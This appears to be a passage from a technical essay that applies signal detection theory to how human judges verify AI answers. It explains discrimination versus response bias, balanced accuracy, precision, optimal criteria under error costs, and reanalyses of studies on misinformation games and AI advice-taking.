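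People also respond to being told how common a target is. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among white blood cells. The students knew the share of cancerous cells in advance and got no feedback during the main trials. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority voting made this worse, because when most individuals are wrong, a larger group is even more likely to be wrong.

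Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells in both conditions. People got feedback on the other third, where the researchers varied the share of cancerous cells. When that share was also 20%, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When it was 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Practice questions and quality checks can therefore shift judges' behavior even when the main test set is balanced.

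*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people's expectations about how common targets are can have different effects depending on whether they come from experience or from instructions. Researchers who test AI answers should therefore report the share of wrong answers in both the practice items and the test set, and what they told judges about the AI.

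### Lopsided examples and lopsided errors

Examples in a training course could have the same effect as practice questions. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on spotting AI-generated images. The lesson included 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after, from a pool that was about half real.

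The lesson seems to have worked mainly by improving the analysts' sensitivity, as d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). If the examples had taught them to expect fakes, they should have called more images fake afterwards. Counting "real" as acceptance, c did move by 0.12 toward rejection, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With only 32 analysts, though, the results are compatible with a shift in c of up to about 0.3.

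The paper's headline result, a 9-point gain in accuracy that came mostly from real images, appears to be a mistake. Half of the analysts judged image set A first and the other half judged set B first. One group improved by about 10 points and the other by 1. The reported 9 points is the difference between these gains, which mainly reflects one set being easier. Comparing accuracy on the same images before and after training gives a gain of 5 or 6 points overall, about 8 on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones.

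Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier training study on AI-generated faces in which accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on fakes and fell by 5 points on real faces. These changes would raise pooled accuracy on a test with equal numbers of real and fake faces, but lower it if fewer than about a fifth of the faces were fake.

Keeping the share equal doesn't guarantee that judges will behave the same way, either. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to decide from symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person made a choice, saw an AI's advice and could then change their mind. They worked with two AI models, and the researchers chose the cases so that each model was wrong in exactly 30 out of 60. One model had learned from balanced data. About 90% of the other's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue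 far too often. (It scored 95.0% on its own training data and 73.2% on a test set without that imbalance, another example of accuracy depending on the mix.)

With the balanced model, people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice 55% of the time, and people who were right at first switched to wrong advice 42% of the time. With the dengue-heavy model, these rates fell to 12% and 25%. Half of the advice was wrong in both cases, yet participants were much more likely to reject advice from the dengue-heavy model. Acceptance of correct advice fell more than acceptance of wrong advice, so sensitivity probably dropped as well. The participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so the frequent dengue diagnoses may have made the model's errors more noticeable and led people to distrust all of its advice.

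### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, whatever share of the answers is wrong, so it equals ½ × (H + 1 − F). Youden's J, which is common in medicine, is H − F. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. A judge who accepts or rejects at random has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a J of 0.

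Both measures remove the arithmetic effect of the share of wrong answers. If a new model gives fewer wrong answers but judges' two error rates stay the same, balanced accuracy stays the same. It can change if judges adjust their judgments to the new mix of correct and wrong answers, because H and F then change.

Balanced accuracy and J also depend on response bias, which is why B has a higher J than A (0.38 to 0.34) despite equal sensitivity. The gap grows with stronger bias. A judge with the same d′ of 0.99 and a c of −1 would have a J of only 0.24. Moving this judge to a neutral criterion would raise balanced accuracy from 62% to 69%. That gain would come entirely from the judge becoming more skeptical, though it could be mistaken for better discrimination.

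### Precision and F-scores

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

precision = (1 − q) × H / [(1 − q) × H + q × F].

How far a user can trust an answer that has passed the check depends heavily on the share of wrong answers. Von Felten and colleagues give the standard example from medicine. Suppose a mammogram flags 80% of women with breast cancer and clears 90% of women without it. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those flagged actually have it.

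The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and H (called recall in this context), an average that stays low if either is low. This table gives precision and F1 for formats A and B, with correct answers as the target.

| Share of wrong answers | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 95% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 63% | 69% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 30% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.47 |

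Precision under A falls from 94% to 30% as the share of wrong answers rises, even though judges behave the same way throughout. B's precision stays higher because, when both formats have the same share of wrong answers, their ranking depends only on the ratio of H to F. If the shares differ, the ranking depends on them too. The "false trust" measure that Palod and colleagues use is 1 minus precision, so it has the same weakness.

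F1 can reverse the ranking even at equal shares, as A and B show, and it depends on which kind of answer counts as the target. When half of the answers are wrong, A has the higher F1 if the target is correct answers (0.72 to 0.69), but B has the higher F1 if the target is errors (0.69 to 0.60). A paper that reports only an F1 score should at least state the target and the share of wrong answers.

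### Recalculating accuracy for the share in use

Anyone who knows both error rates can estimate accuracy at a different share by putting the new q into the formula. If a hospital tests format A on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers but expects 10% to be wrong in practice, it should expect 80.6% accuracy instead of 67%. It can recalculate precision the same way. A rough forecast of the share is often enough. To choose between A and B on accuracy, the hospital only needs to know whether more or less than 44% of the answers will be wrong.

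Some papers give only pooled accuracy, the share of answers judges accepted and the share that were wrong. These are enough to recover both rates:

H = (accepted + accuracy − q) / [2 × (1 − q)]

F = ½ + (accepted − accuracy) / (2q)

In the lie detection studies, people believed 57% of statements and judged 54% correctly. With an even split of truths and lies, H, the share of truths believed, is 0.57 + 0.54 − 0.50, or 61%. F, the share of lies believed, is 0.57 − 0.54 + 0.50, or 53%, so people judged the other 47% of lies correctly. These match the accuracies Bond and DePaulo reported, 61% on truths and 47% on lies.

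The recalculation assumes that judges will accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test. Suppose that judges using format A learn that the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, and their c moves from −0.50 to −0.80. They now accept 90% of correct answers, and the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 50% to 62%. Their accuracy is 85%, higher than the predicted 80.6%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a correct one.

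Researchers can check for such a shift by giving some judges a set of answers with the share of wrong answers expected in use. This takes many more judgments when errors are rare. If 2% of answers are wrong, a judge has to read 1,000 answers to see 20 wrong ones.

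## Telling better discrimination from a shift toward trust or skepticism

Researchers can stop the share of wrong answers from distorting a comparison by showing the same answers in an old format and a new one. If judges then do better with the new format, it is tempting to conclude that it makes answers easier to check. The argument goes like this:

1. Judges got more verdicts right with the new format than with the old one.
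2. The answers were otherwise the same, and so were the judges and their instructions.
3. Therefore, the new format made it easier to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

A good experiment can establish both premises because random assignment makes the groups of judges comparable. Together, the premises show that the format caused the improvement in accuracy. But it doesn't follow that the format improved discrimination, because a format can also raise accuracy by moving the judges' criterion to a better place.

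When judges switch from format A to format B, their false acceptance rate falls by 19 points, their false rejection rate rises by 15, and their accuracy on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers rises by 2. But d′ stays the same, so the judges have only become more skeptical. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that B makes answers easier to check. On a test with few wrong answers, A has the higher accuracy, so the same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion.

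Balanced accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because it too rises when biased judges become more neutral. In the standard model it is

balanced accuracy = ½ [Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)],

which is highest when c is 0, where it equals Φ(d′/2).

This maximum provides a rough test. If balanced accuracy with the new format is clearly above Φ(d′/2), using the d′ from the old format, a change in bias can't fully explain the gain. Format C's 76.5% is well above the 69% that judges with format A's sensitivity could reach with any criterion, so a change in bias alone can't explain its gain. A smaller gain might come from either better discrimination or a change in bias.

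Balanced accuracy can also fall when discrimination improves. If a new format raises d′ from 0.99 to 1.20 but moves c from 0 to −0.80, judges will accept 92% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones, and balanced accuracy will fall from 69% to 67%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would reject the format even though it made answers easier to check.

### How the two acceptance rates can change

The two acceptance rates sometimes settle the question without any calculation.

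| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| More | Fewer | Judges discriminate better |
| Fewer | More | Judges discriminate worse |
| More | More | Judges accept more readily, and may discriminate better, worse or equally well |
| Fewer | Fewer | Judges accept less readily, and may discriminate better, worse or equally well |

When the rates move in opposite directions, discrimination has changed even if the model's normal curves are wrong, because a change in the criterion alone can't cause this. If one rate changes and the other stays the same, as between A and C, discrimination has normally changed too, but sampling error makes this harder to see. With 100 independent judgments, an acceptance rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a rate that looks unchanged may have moved a little.

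If both rates rise or both fall, discrimination has changed only if the new rates lie off the old ROC curve. Suppose a change to format B makes judges accept 50% of wrong answers instead of 31%. If only their criterion has moved, they should accept 84% of correct answers. If they accept 90%, d′ has risen to 1.28. If they accept 75%, d′ has fallen to 0.67, even though they now accept more correct answers than before.

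### Percentage points and d′

Many researchers test for an *interaction* between format and correctness, meaning that a format affects acceptance of correct and wrong answers differently. This seems like a sensible way to rule out a change in bias, because one might expect a format that only made judges more skeptical to reduce acceptance of both by the same amount.

However, a shift in the criterion usually changes the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers by different numbers of percentage points. Between A and B, acceptance falls by 15 points for correct answers and by 19 for wrong ones, so the interaction is 4 points. In standard deviations, z(H) and z(F) both fall by 0.50, so d′ doesn't change. The percentage-point changes differ because a normal curve is tallest in the middle. Under A, the criterion is in the middle of the wrong-answer curve, where many impressions lie close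 together, but in the lower part of the correct-answer curve, where there are fewer. Raising it therefore excludes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

A significance test won't reveal this mistake, because the interaction in percentage points is real. With about 2,000 independent judgments for each combination of format and correctness, a study would have roughly an even chance of finding the 4-point interaction significant. If judges started with a c of −1 instead of −0.50, the interaction would be 14 points, and about 140 judgments per combination would give the same chance.

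d′ can also change when the interaction is zero. If acceptance of correct answers falls from 97% to 87% and acceptance of wrong ones falls from 50% to 40%, the interaction is zero because both fall by 10 points, but d′ falls from 1.88 to 1.38.

Differences in average ratings have the same problem. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, warn that a larger gap between the average ratings of true and false items can wrongly suggest that people have become better at telling them apart. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating equals 1 plus the number of cutoffs the item passes, from "at least 2" to "at least 7". The gap between the two averages is therefore the sum of H − F (Youden's J) over those six cutoffs, and it depends on bias because J does.

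Ratios don't separate better discrimination from a shift toward trust or skepticism either. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes how researchers who studied police line-ups drew the wrong conclusion from a ratio. Witnesses who saw the faces one at a time identified fewer culprits than witnesses who saw them all together, but their false identifications fell proportionally more. The ratio of correct to false identifications therefore favored showing faces one at a time. Mickes and colleagues drew ROC curves in 2012 and reached the opposite conclusion. The ratio of H to F rises in the same way from 1.68 in format A to 2.23 in format B.

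This assumes that the ROC curve is bowed. If it were a straight line with a slope of 1, d′ would be the misleading measure. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that straight ROC curves are rare in psychology, and their curves for judgments of news were bowed.

### The dispute over misinformation games

The best-documented dispute of this kind is about games that teach people to spot misinformation. In *Bad News*, a game of about 15 minutes, the player spreads fake news online using techniques such as conspiracy theories and impersonation, and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Both draw on *inoculation theory*, the idea that exposing people to a weak dose of misinformation helps them resist it later, much as a vaccine protects against disease.

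Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, had people rate the reliability of the same headlines before and after playing either the game *Bad News* or Tetris. Ratings of fake headlines fell 0.60 standard deviations more in the *Bad News* group, and the researchers concluded that the game worked. People had rated 18 fake headlines and 3 true ones, but the paper left out the results for the true ones. Without those results, readers can't tell whether players had become better at spotting fakes or more skeptical of all headlines.

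Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed this experiment and others, from five papers in total. They treated true headlines as the signal and used each point on the seven-point rating scale as a possible cutoff, which gave them an ROC curve for each person. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve and bias by an index from −1 to 1, on which higher values mean more skepticism.

In the 2020 experiment, the average area under the curve was 0.73 before playing *Bad News* and 0.75 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The bias index rose from 0.07 to 0.24, compared with a rise from 0.03 to 0.07 in the Tetris group. The *Bad News* players had lowered their ratings of both true and fake headlines.

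This table shows the changes for all the experiments combined, in standard deviations.

| Change after playing | Misinformation game | Tetris or no game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Skepticism | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

The games clearly made people more skeptical in these experiments. The evidence that they had no effect on discrimination is weaker, because the estimate of 0.08 is imprecise. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which includes improvements large enough to be useful.

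In the largest experiment in the reanalysis, with 13,564 players, people believed fake headlines less after playing *Bad News* and believed true ones about as much as before. Although this is the clearest pattern of improvement, a general increase in skepticism could also have produced it, because the game was unlikely to make people doubt the two true headlines, which covered things they had seen on the news for months. One said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, and the other was about Brexit. Players gave these headlines the top reliability rating 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for the true headlines in the 2020 experiment. Tests of AI answers could have the same problem if the correct answers are obvious and the wrong ones are obscure.

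*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of Canadian undergraduates, with 353 participants and more true headlines than in the original. Belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and by 0.51 for true ones. After the games, the *Bad News* and Tetris groups discriminated about equally well, and the data were 8.4 times as likely if the game had no effect on discrimination as if it had one.

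A study of 1,002 people in India found a substantial improvement of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. But the group that saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so an easier second set doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Each set had only two true headlines, which is very few for measuring belief in true news.

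The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), suggests that the design of the experiments may explain why the games' players became more skeptical, since people may become suspicious when most of the items are false. This is plausible because people do adjust to the mix of items they see, but the Tetris players in the 2020 experiment saw the same mix and hardly changed. In a later experiment on *Go Viral!*, half of the headlines were true, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players still became more skeptical right after the game without discriminating any better.

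Some of the games' developers added exercises that gave players feedback on their judgments (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). In one experiment with 2,558 people, as Seabrooke and colleagues summarize it, skepticism rose by 0.35 standard deviations after *Bad News* alone and by 0.16 after the game with feedback. Discrimination improved by 0.06 with feedback and did not improve without it. The gain in discrimination was tiny, but feedback seems to limit the unwanted skepticism. The exercises also give people practice in recognizing true news, which *Bad News* offers little of.

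The most direct reply is a much larger reanalysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more skeptical or more trusting overall.

In the newsletter article *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious warning signs, combining them won't remove it. The critics' evidence isn't fully independent either, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also co-wrote the Indian study. The Canadian replications, which come from a separate group, support the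 critics.

Inoculation probably improves discrimination a little, at least for some kinds of misinformation. This is consistent with the large reanalysis and with the imprecise estimate in the earlier one. Whether inoculation also makes people more skeptical is less clear, because the two reanalyses reached opposite conclusions about games. The choice of headlines may explain part of the disagreement. In one experiment with two sets of headlines, *Bad News* made people more skeptical of the more ambiguous set but had little effect on the other. Researchers have begun to plan checks for increased skepticism before running their studies. For example, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) had a preregistered question about whether the videos would make people rate all content as more manipulative.

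### Experiments that separate the explanations

If a new format lowers acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, it may only be making judges more skeptical. Researchers can test this by adding a group that sees the old format with a warning, such as "Many of these answers are wrong, so accept one only if you are confident." Clayton and colleagues, whom Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite, found in 2020 that a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both true and false headlines. According to *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, Hoes and colleagues found that more specific help, in the form of fact-checks and media literacy tips, may also make people more suspicious of all information.

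Ideally, researchers would try several warnings and choose one that lowers the false acceptance rate to that of the new format. They could then compare acceptance of correct answers directly, without assumptions about the shape of the ROC curve. If judges who use format A with a warning accept 31% of wrong answers and 69% of correct ones, the warning does everything that B does. Judges using C also accept 31% of wrong answers but 84% of correct ones, so C improves discrimination more than the warning does. For a format that raises acceptance, the control group should instead hear that the AI is usually right.

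A warning might also make people read more carefully, which could raise d′. The comparison would then no longer isolate bias, but it would still show whether a company could get the same benefit from one sentence of instructions instead of a new format.

Apart from the training, the control group's experience should be as similar as possible to the trained group's. Seabrooke and colleagues criticize Tetris as a control because it differs from *Bad News* in many ways; for example, Tetris players see no misinformation. They would prefer a game with the same material and game elements but no training in spotting fakes.

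Researchers can also trace an ROC curve for each format by varying how much judges lose for each type of error. In one condition, judges might lose three cents for accepting a wrong answer and one cent for rejecting a correct one. In another, both errors would cost two cents, and in a third, the first condition's penalties would be swapped. The table shows what might happen with the three invented formats. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers accepted, then the share of correct answers accepted.

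| Costlier error | Format A | Format B | Format C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 31% / 69% | 16% / 50% | 16% / 69% |
| Neither | 50% / 84% | 31% / 69% | 31% / 84% |
| False rejection | 69% / 93% | 50% / 84% | 50% / 93% |

In every row, judges accept more answers with A than with B. But two of A's three results also appear in B's column, and all of A's and B's results lie on the same curve, so payoffs alone can make judges using one format behave like judges using the other. C's results all lie on a higher curve. For example, at a false acceptance rate of 31%, judges accept 84% of correct answers with C and 69% with A or B.

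Varying the payoffs takes about three times as many judgments, and judges need new answers for each payoff because they may remember the old ones. Confidence ratings require fewer judgments because each judge provides several cutoffs at once, as in the reanalysis of the games. But varying the payoffs shows which answers judges accept when the stakes change, while ratings give only indirect evidence of this.

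When the new format adds an explanation, researchers can test whether its content matters by giving another group of judges filler that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. The filler might restate the question, say that the solution applies the relevant principles step by step, and then repeat the answer. If its length and layout are the same for correct and wrong answers, it can't help judges tell them apart, but it may still make both look better.

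Suppose judges who see only the answer accept 31% of wrong answers and 69% of correct ones. With the empty text, they accept 50% and 84%, and with a real explanation, 50% and 93%. The empty text shifts judges toward trust without changing d′. With the real explanation, they accept no more wrong answers than with the empty text but 9 points more of the correct ones, and d′ rises by about half a standard deviation. The explanation's content therefore helps judges, while its appearance seems to account for the extra wrong answers they accept. The designers might try to keep the content and present it less persuasively. If d′ were no higher with the real explanation than with the empty text, the content would be giving judges no measurable help.

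Empty text isn't perfectly neutral. It may distract judges from checking the answer, and those who notice that it is uninformative may become suspicious of the answer. Its writer should not know which answers are correct, because even a slightly more confident tone beside the correct ones would give judges a real clue.

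## When a change in response bias is worth having

Someone who runs a hospital might not care whether a format improves discrimination or only makes judges more skeptical. If the judges were too trusting, more skepticism will prevent harm either way.

This is right if the judges really were too trusting, but a negative c doesn't show that they were. A judge may have good reason to set the criterion away from the midpoint, and the same c can be too trusting for one job and too cautious for another. To find out which, we need to know how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

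### The best criterion

Suppose many answers make the same impression, x, on a judge. Let q be the share of wrong answers overall, and let f_correct(x) and f_wrong(x) be the heights of the two curves at x. Accepting all these answers has an expected cost proportional to

q × f_wrong(x) × cost of a false acceptance,

and rejecting them all has an expected cost proportional to

(1 − q) × f_correct(x) × cost of a false rejection.

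The judge should accept if the first amount is smaller, which means accepting if

f_correct(x) / f_wrong(x) > [q / (1 − q)] × [cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection].

The left side is the likelihood ratio. The right side is its best cutoff, β\*. Since ln β = c × d′, the best criterion is

c\* = ln β\* / d′.

On a graph, this is where the two curves cross after each is scaled by how common that kind of answer is and by the penalty for misjudging it. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses the same crossing point, with rewards in place of penalties, as a benchmark for animals' choices.

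The "cost" of an error here is how much worse it is to misjudge an answer than to judge it correctly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses this definition in its version of the formula, which applies to people working with an automatic classifier. Suppose every rejected answer goes to an expert who charges $50, and acting on a wrong answer does $100 of damage. Rejecting a correct answer wastes $50. Accepting a wrong one does $100 of damage but saves the $50 fee, so both errors cost $50.

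Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1 and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. If the two kinds of error are equally costly, β\* is 1/9 and c\* is about −2.2, so the judge should accept almost everything, including 95.5% of the wrong answers. Because correct answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, the judge should reject an answer only if a wrong answer is at least nine times as likely as a correct one to give the same impression.

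If a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, β\* is 20/9 and c\* is about +0.8. The same judge should then accept only 38% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

The formula uses the average cost of an error, which rare disasters can dominate. If nine in ten false acceptances cost the same as a false rejection and the tenth costs 191 times as much, the average false acceptance costs 20 times as much as a false rejection. A judge who thinks only about the typical case will set the criterion at −2.2 when it should be +0.8. Averaging the best criteria for the mild and severe cases also gives the wrong answer, about −1.7 here. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues make this point in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (2015), using the example of a cyclist who might get caught in light or heavy rain.

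Because the formula divides by d′, judges who discriminate poorly should use more extreme criteria. With a d′ of 2, the two best criteria are only −1.1 and +0.4. A judge who can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones should rely mostly on the share of answers that are correct and on how bad each kind of error is.

### What the three formats cost

This table gives the expected cost per 1,000 answers when 100 are wrong. A false rejection costs one unit throughout.

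| | False acceptance costs 1 | False acceptance costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Format A | 194 | 1,144 |
| Format B | 310 | 899 |
| Format C | 175 | 764 |
| Accept everything | 100 | 2,000 |
| Reject everything | 900 | 900 |
| Best criterion with the d′ of A and B | 99 | 753 |
| Best criterion with the d′ of C | 89 | 576 |

Under A, for example, judges reject 144 of the 900 correct answers and accept 50 of the 100 wrong ones. That comes to 144 + 50 = 194 units in the first column and 144 + 1,000 = 1,144 in the second.

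Moving from A to B is a pure skepticism shift. It raises the cost by 60% when the errors are equally bad and lowers it by 21% when false acceptances are 20 times as bad. It breaks even when

cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection = [(1 − q) / q] × (fall in H / fall in F),

which is 9 × 15/19, or about 7. So the hospital may well be right to prefer B, and the trivia app right to prefer A.

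At equal costs, all three formats do worse than accepting everything. Even the judges under A, who seem trusting with a c of −0.50, are far too skeptical. With the best criterion, they would save one unit per 1,000 answers compared with no checking, too little to justify their time. In the other column, B saves one unit compared with rejecting everything.

A well-placed criterion can also reduce cost more than better discrimination does. When false acceptances cost 20 times as much, judges with the lower d′ and the best criterion have a cost of 753, slightly below the 764 for format C as it stands. This strongly supports the hospital manager's objection.

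The same arithmetic can show that skepticism does harm. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of how another model had supposedly verified them. When the reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about, a detailed account raised the false rejection rate from 39% to 60% and lowered the false acceptance rate from 1.4% to 0%. With half of the recommendations wrong, the expected number of errors per 1,000 rose from 202 to 300. The extra skepticism would be worthwhile only if a false acceptance were at least about 15 times as bad as a false rejection, or about 135 times as bad if one recommendation in ten were wrong. These ratios are uncertain because 1.4% amounts to only about four false acceptances.

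### When people disagree with an AI

People who already have their own opinion may be too skeptical of an AI. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets containing judgments by 1,229 people. In two, dermatologists examined skin lesions, and in another two, doctors examined growths in colonoscopy videos. In the others, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, and whether offenders would be rearrested.

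People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in disagreements that made up 21% of all cases and wrong in disagreements that made up 13%. The acceptance rates in these disagreements, 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice, give:

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½ × (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

People were poor at telling good advice from bad and had a clear bias toward rejecting advice. These values come from rates pooled over ten very different tasks, and only from cases where the person disagreed with the AI, so they don't show how well anyone would judge AI answers in general.

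If rejecting correct advice and adopting wrong advice are equally bad, β\* is 13/21 and the best c is about −1.1. People would then adopt 91% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice, and be right in 63% of disagreements instead of 52%. If they followed the AI every time, they would be right in 62%. Either policy would raise accuracy over all cases by about 4 percentage points, close to the 4.5 points that Berger and colleagues gained by having a second person settle disagreements. That method needed the second person in 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

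But people's actual criterion would be the best one if following wrong advice were about twice as harmful as rejecting correct advice, which is plausible. In medicine, the harm also depends on what the AI recommends. Wrongly accepting "benign" may mean a missed cancer, while wrongly accepting "malignant" may mean an unnecessary biopsy. If both recommendations are equally likely to be wrong, doctors should therefore demand more evidence before accepting "benign" than before accepting "malignant".

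Berger and colleagues built a model to work out when taking more advice would help. If p is the person's accuracy alone and a is the AI's, then

accuracy with advice = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H.

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person rightly rejects the AI's answer, and where the person rightly switches to it. The model assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, and that the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

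In the hotel review dataset, the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate, which is close to chance. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 87% of disagreements. People had little ability to tell when the AI was wrong, so they would have done much better by deferring to it. In the book review dataset, people were 88% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate, so under the same assumption the AI would be wrong in 58% of disagreements. People's criterion was already close to neutral, and they could not improve much without getting better at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

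The model correctly predicted whether advice or the second-person method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This overstates how well it predicts, because H and F came from the same decisions that the model was predicting. For four of the datasets, the researchers also had to infer H and F by comparing people who saw advice with others who didn't. When nobody in the unaided group disagreed with the AI, they recorded acceptance as zero, which makes people look more resistant to advice than they were.

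Four datasets included versions in which the AI explained its advice, with another 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected d′ or people's willingness to take advice.

Explanations did help with the hotel reviews, but perhaps only by making people trust the AI more. The researchers' estimates imply that a heatmap highlighting words in the review raised accuracy by about 11 points over the AI's verdict alone. A random heatmap raised it by about 7 points, and telling people how accurate the AI was raised it by about 13. Neither a random heatmap nor a statement that is the same for every review can help people tell which verdicts are wrong, so both probably worked by increasing trust that had been too low. Trust remained too low even then, because Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), who reanalysed the same experiment in *A Decision Theoretic Framework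 for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that people would have done better in every condition by always following the AI.

### Should a bias shift count as a benefit?

The hotel review results show that a shift in bias can help. One sentence about the AI's accuracy helped more than any of the explanations, so a designer should try simple options like that first. Another option is to pay judges according to how serious their errors are in practice.

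Instructions and incentives may not shift people's criterion far enough, however. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed an experiment in which people earned four times as much for recognizing a high tone as for recognizing a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, leaning toward "high", but people without anxiety or low mood averaged only −0.13. People commonly stop between the neutral criterion and the best one, and Lynn and colleagues also report that people don't easily adapt to payoffs. Douer and Meyer found that people who were bad at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. A format is therefore worth using if it reliably moves judges to the best criterion where instructions fail.

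The right place for the criterion changes. The AI may improve, or a format tested on trivia may end up in a clinic, and the shift that helped will then do harm. Judges may adjust to a new share of wrong answers without help, but they can't be relied on to adjust by the right amount. Users of the same product also differ. If some lose 20 times as much from a false acceptance as from a false rejection and others lose the same from both, no single shift suits everyone. An instruction is easier to change for each group than a format.

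For the same reason, a shift toward trust isn't necessarily harmful. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Their baseline criterion was 1.16, which means they strongly favored answering "no". Recommendations from an AI lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, with no significant change in d′ or accuracy. If the theme was present about half the time and both errors mattered equally, the best criterion was 0, so the recommendations moved people toward it. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and favor designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable.

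Guo and colleagues try to measure separately how much people lose from a badly placed criterion and how much from poor discrimination. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in every case. *Reliance loss* is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. *Discrimination loss* is the rest of the person's shortfall, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. On law school admission questions, with an AI about as accurate as the participants, reliance loss was very small and discrimination loss was large.

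This suggests that helping people to discriminate offers more room for improvement, but a bias shift could still be useful. Suppose an AI is right in 60% of disagreements, and someone who can't tell when it is right follows it at random 60% of the time. They will be right 52% of the time. Their reliance loss is zero, because an ideal judge who always knew when the AI was right would also follow it 60% of the time. But they could be right 60% of the time by always following the AI.

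Unlike a bias shift, better discrimination never makes a judge with a well-placed criterion do worse, and usually makes them do better, whatever the costs of errors and the share of wrong answers. This is because a higher ROC curve gives a lower false acceptance rate at every false rejection rate. The size of the benefit varies a lot. In the example with 10% wrong answers, raising d′ from 0.99 to 1.49 saves 177 units per 1,000 answers if false acceptances cost 20 times as much as false rejections, but only 10 if the costs are equal.

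## Experiments on explanations and evidence shown to human judges

Designers often add explanations, sources or confidence scores to an AI's answers to help judges tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected d′. Newer experiments have tested formats typical of language models, which write fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right.

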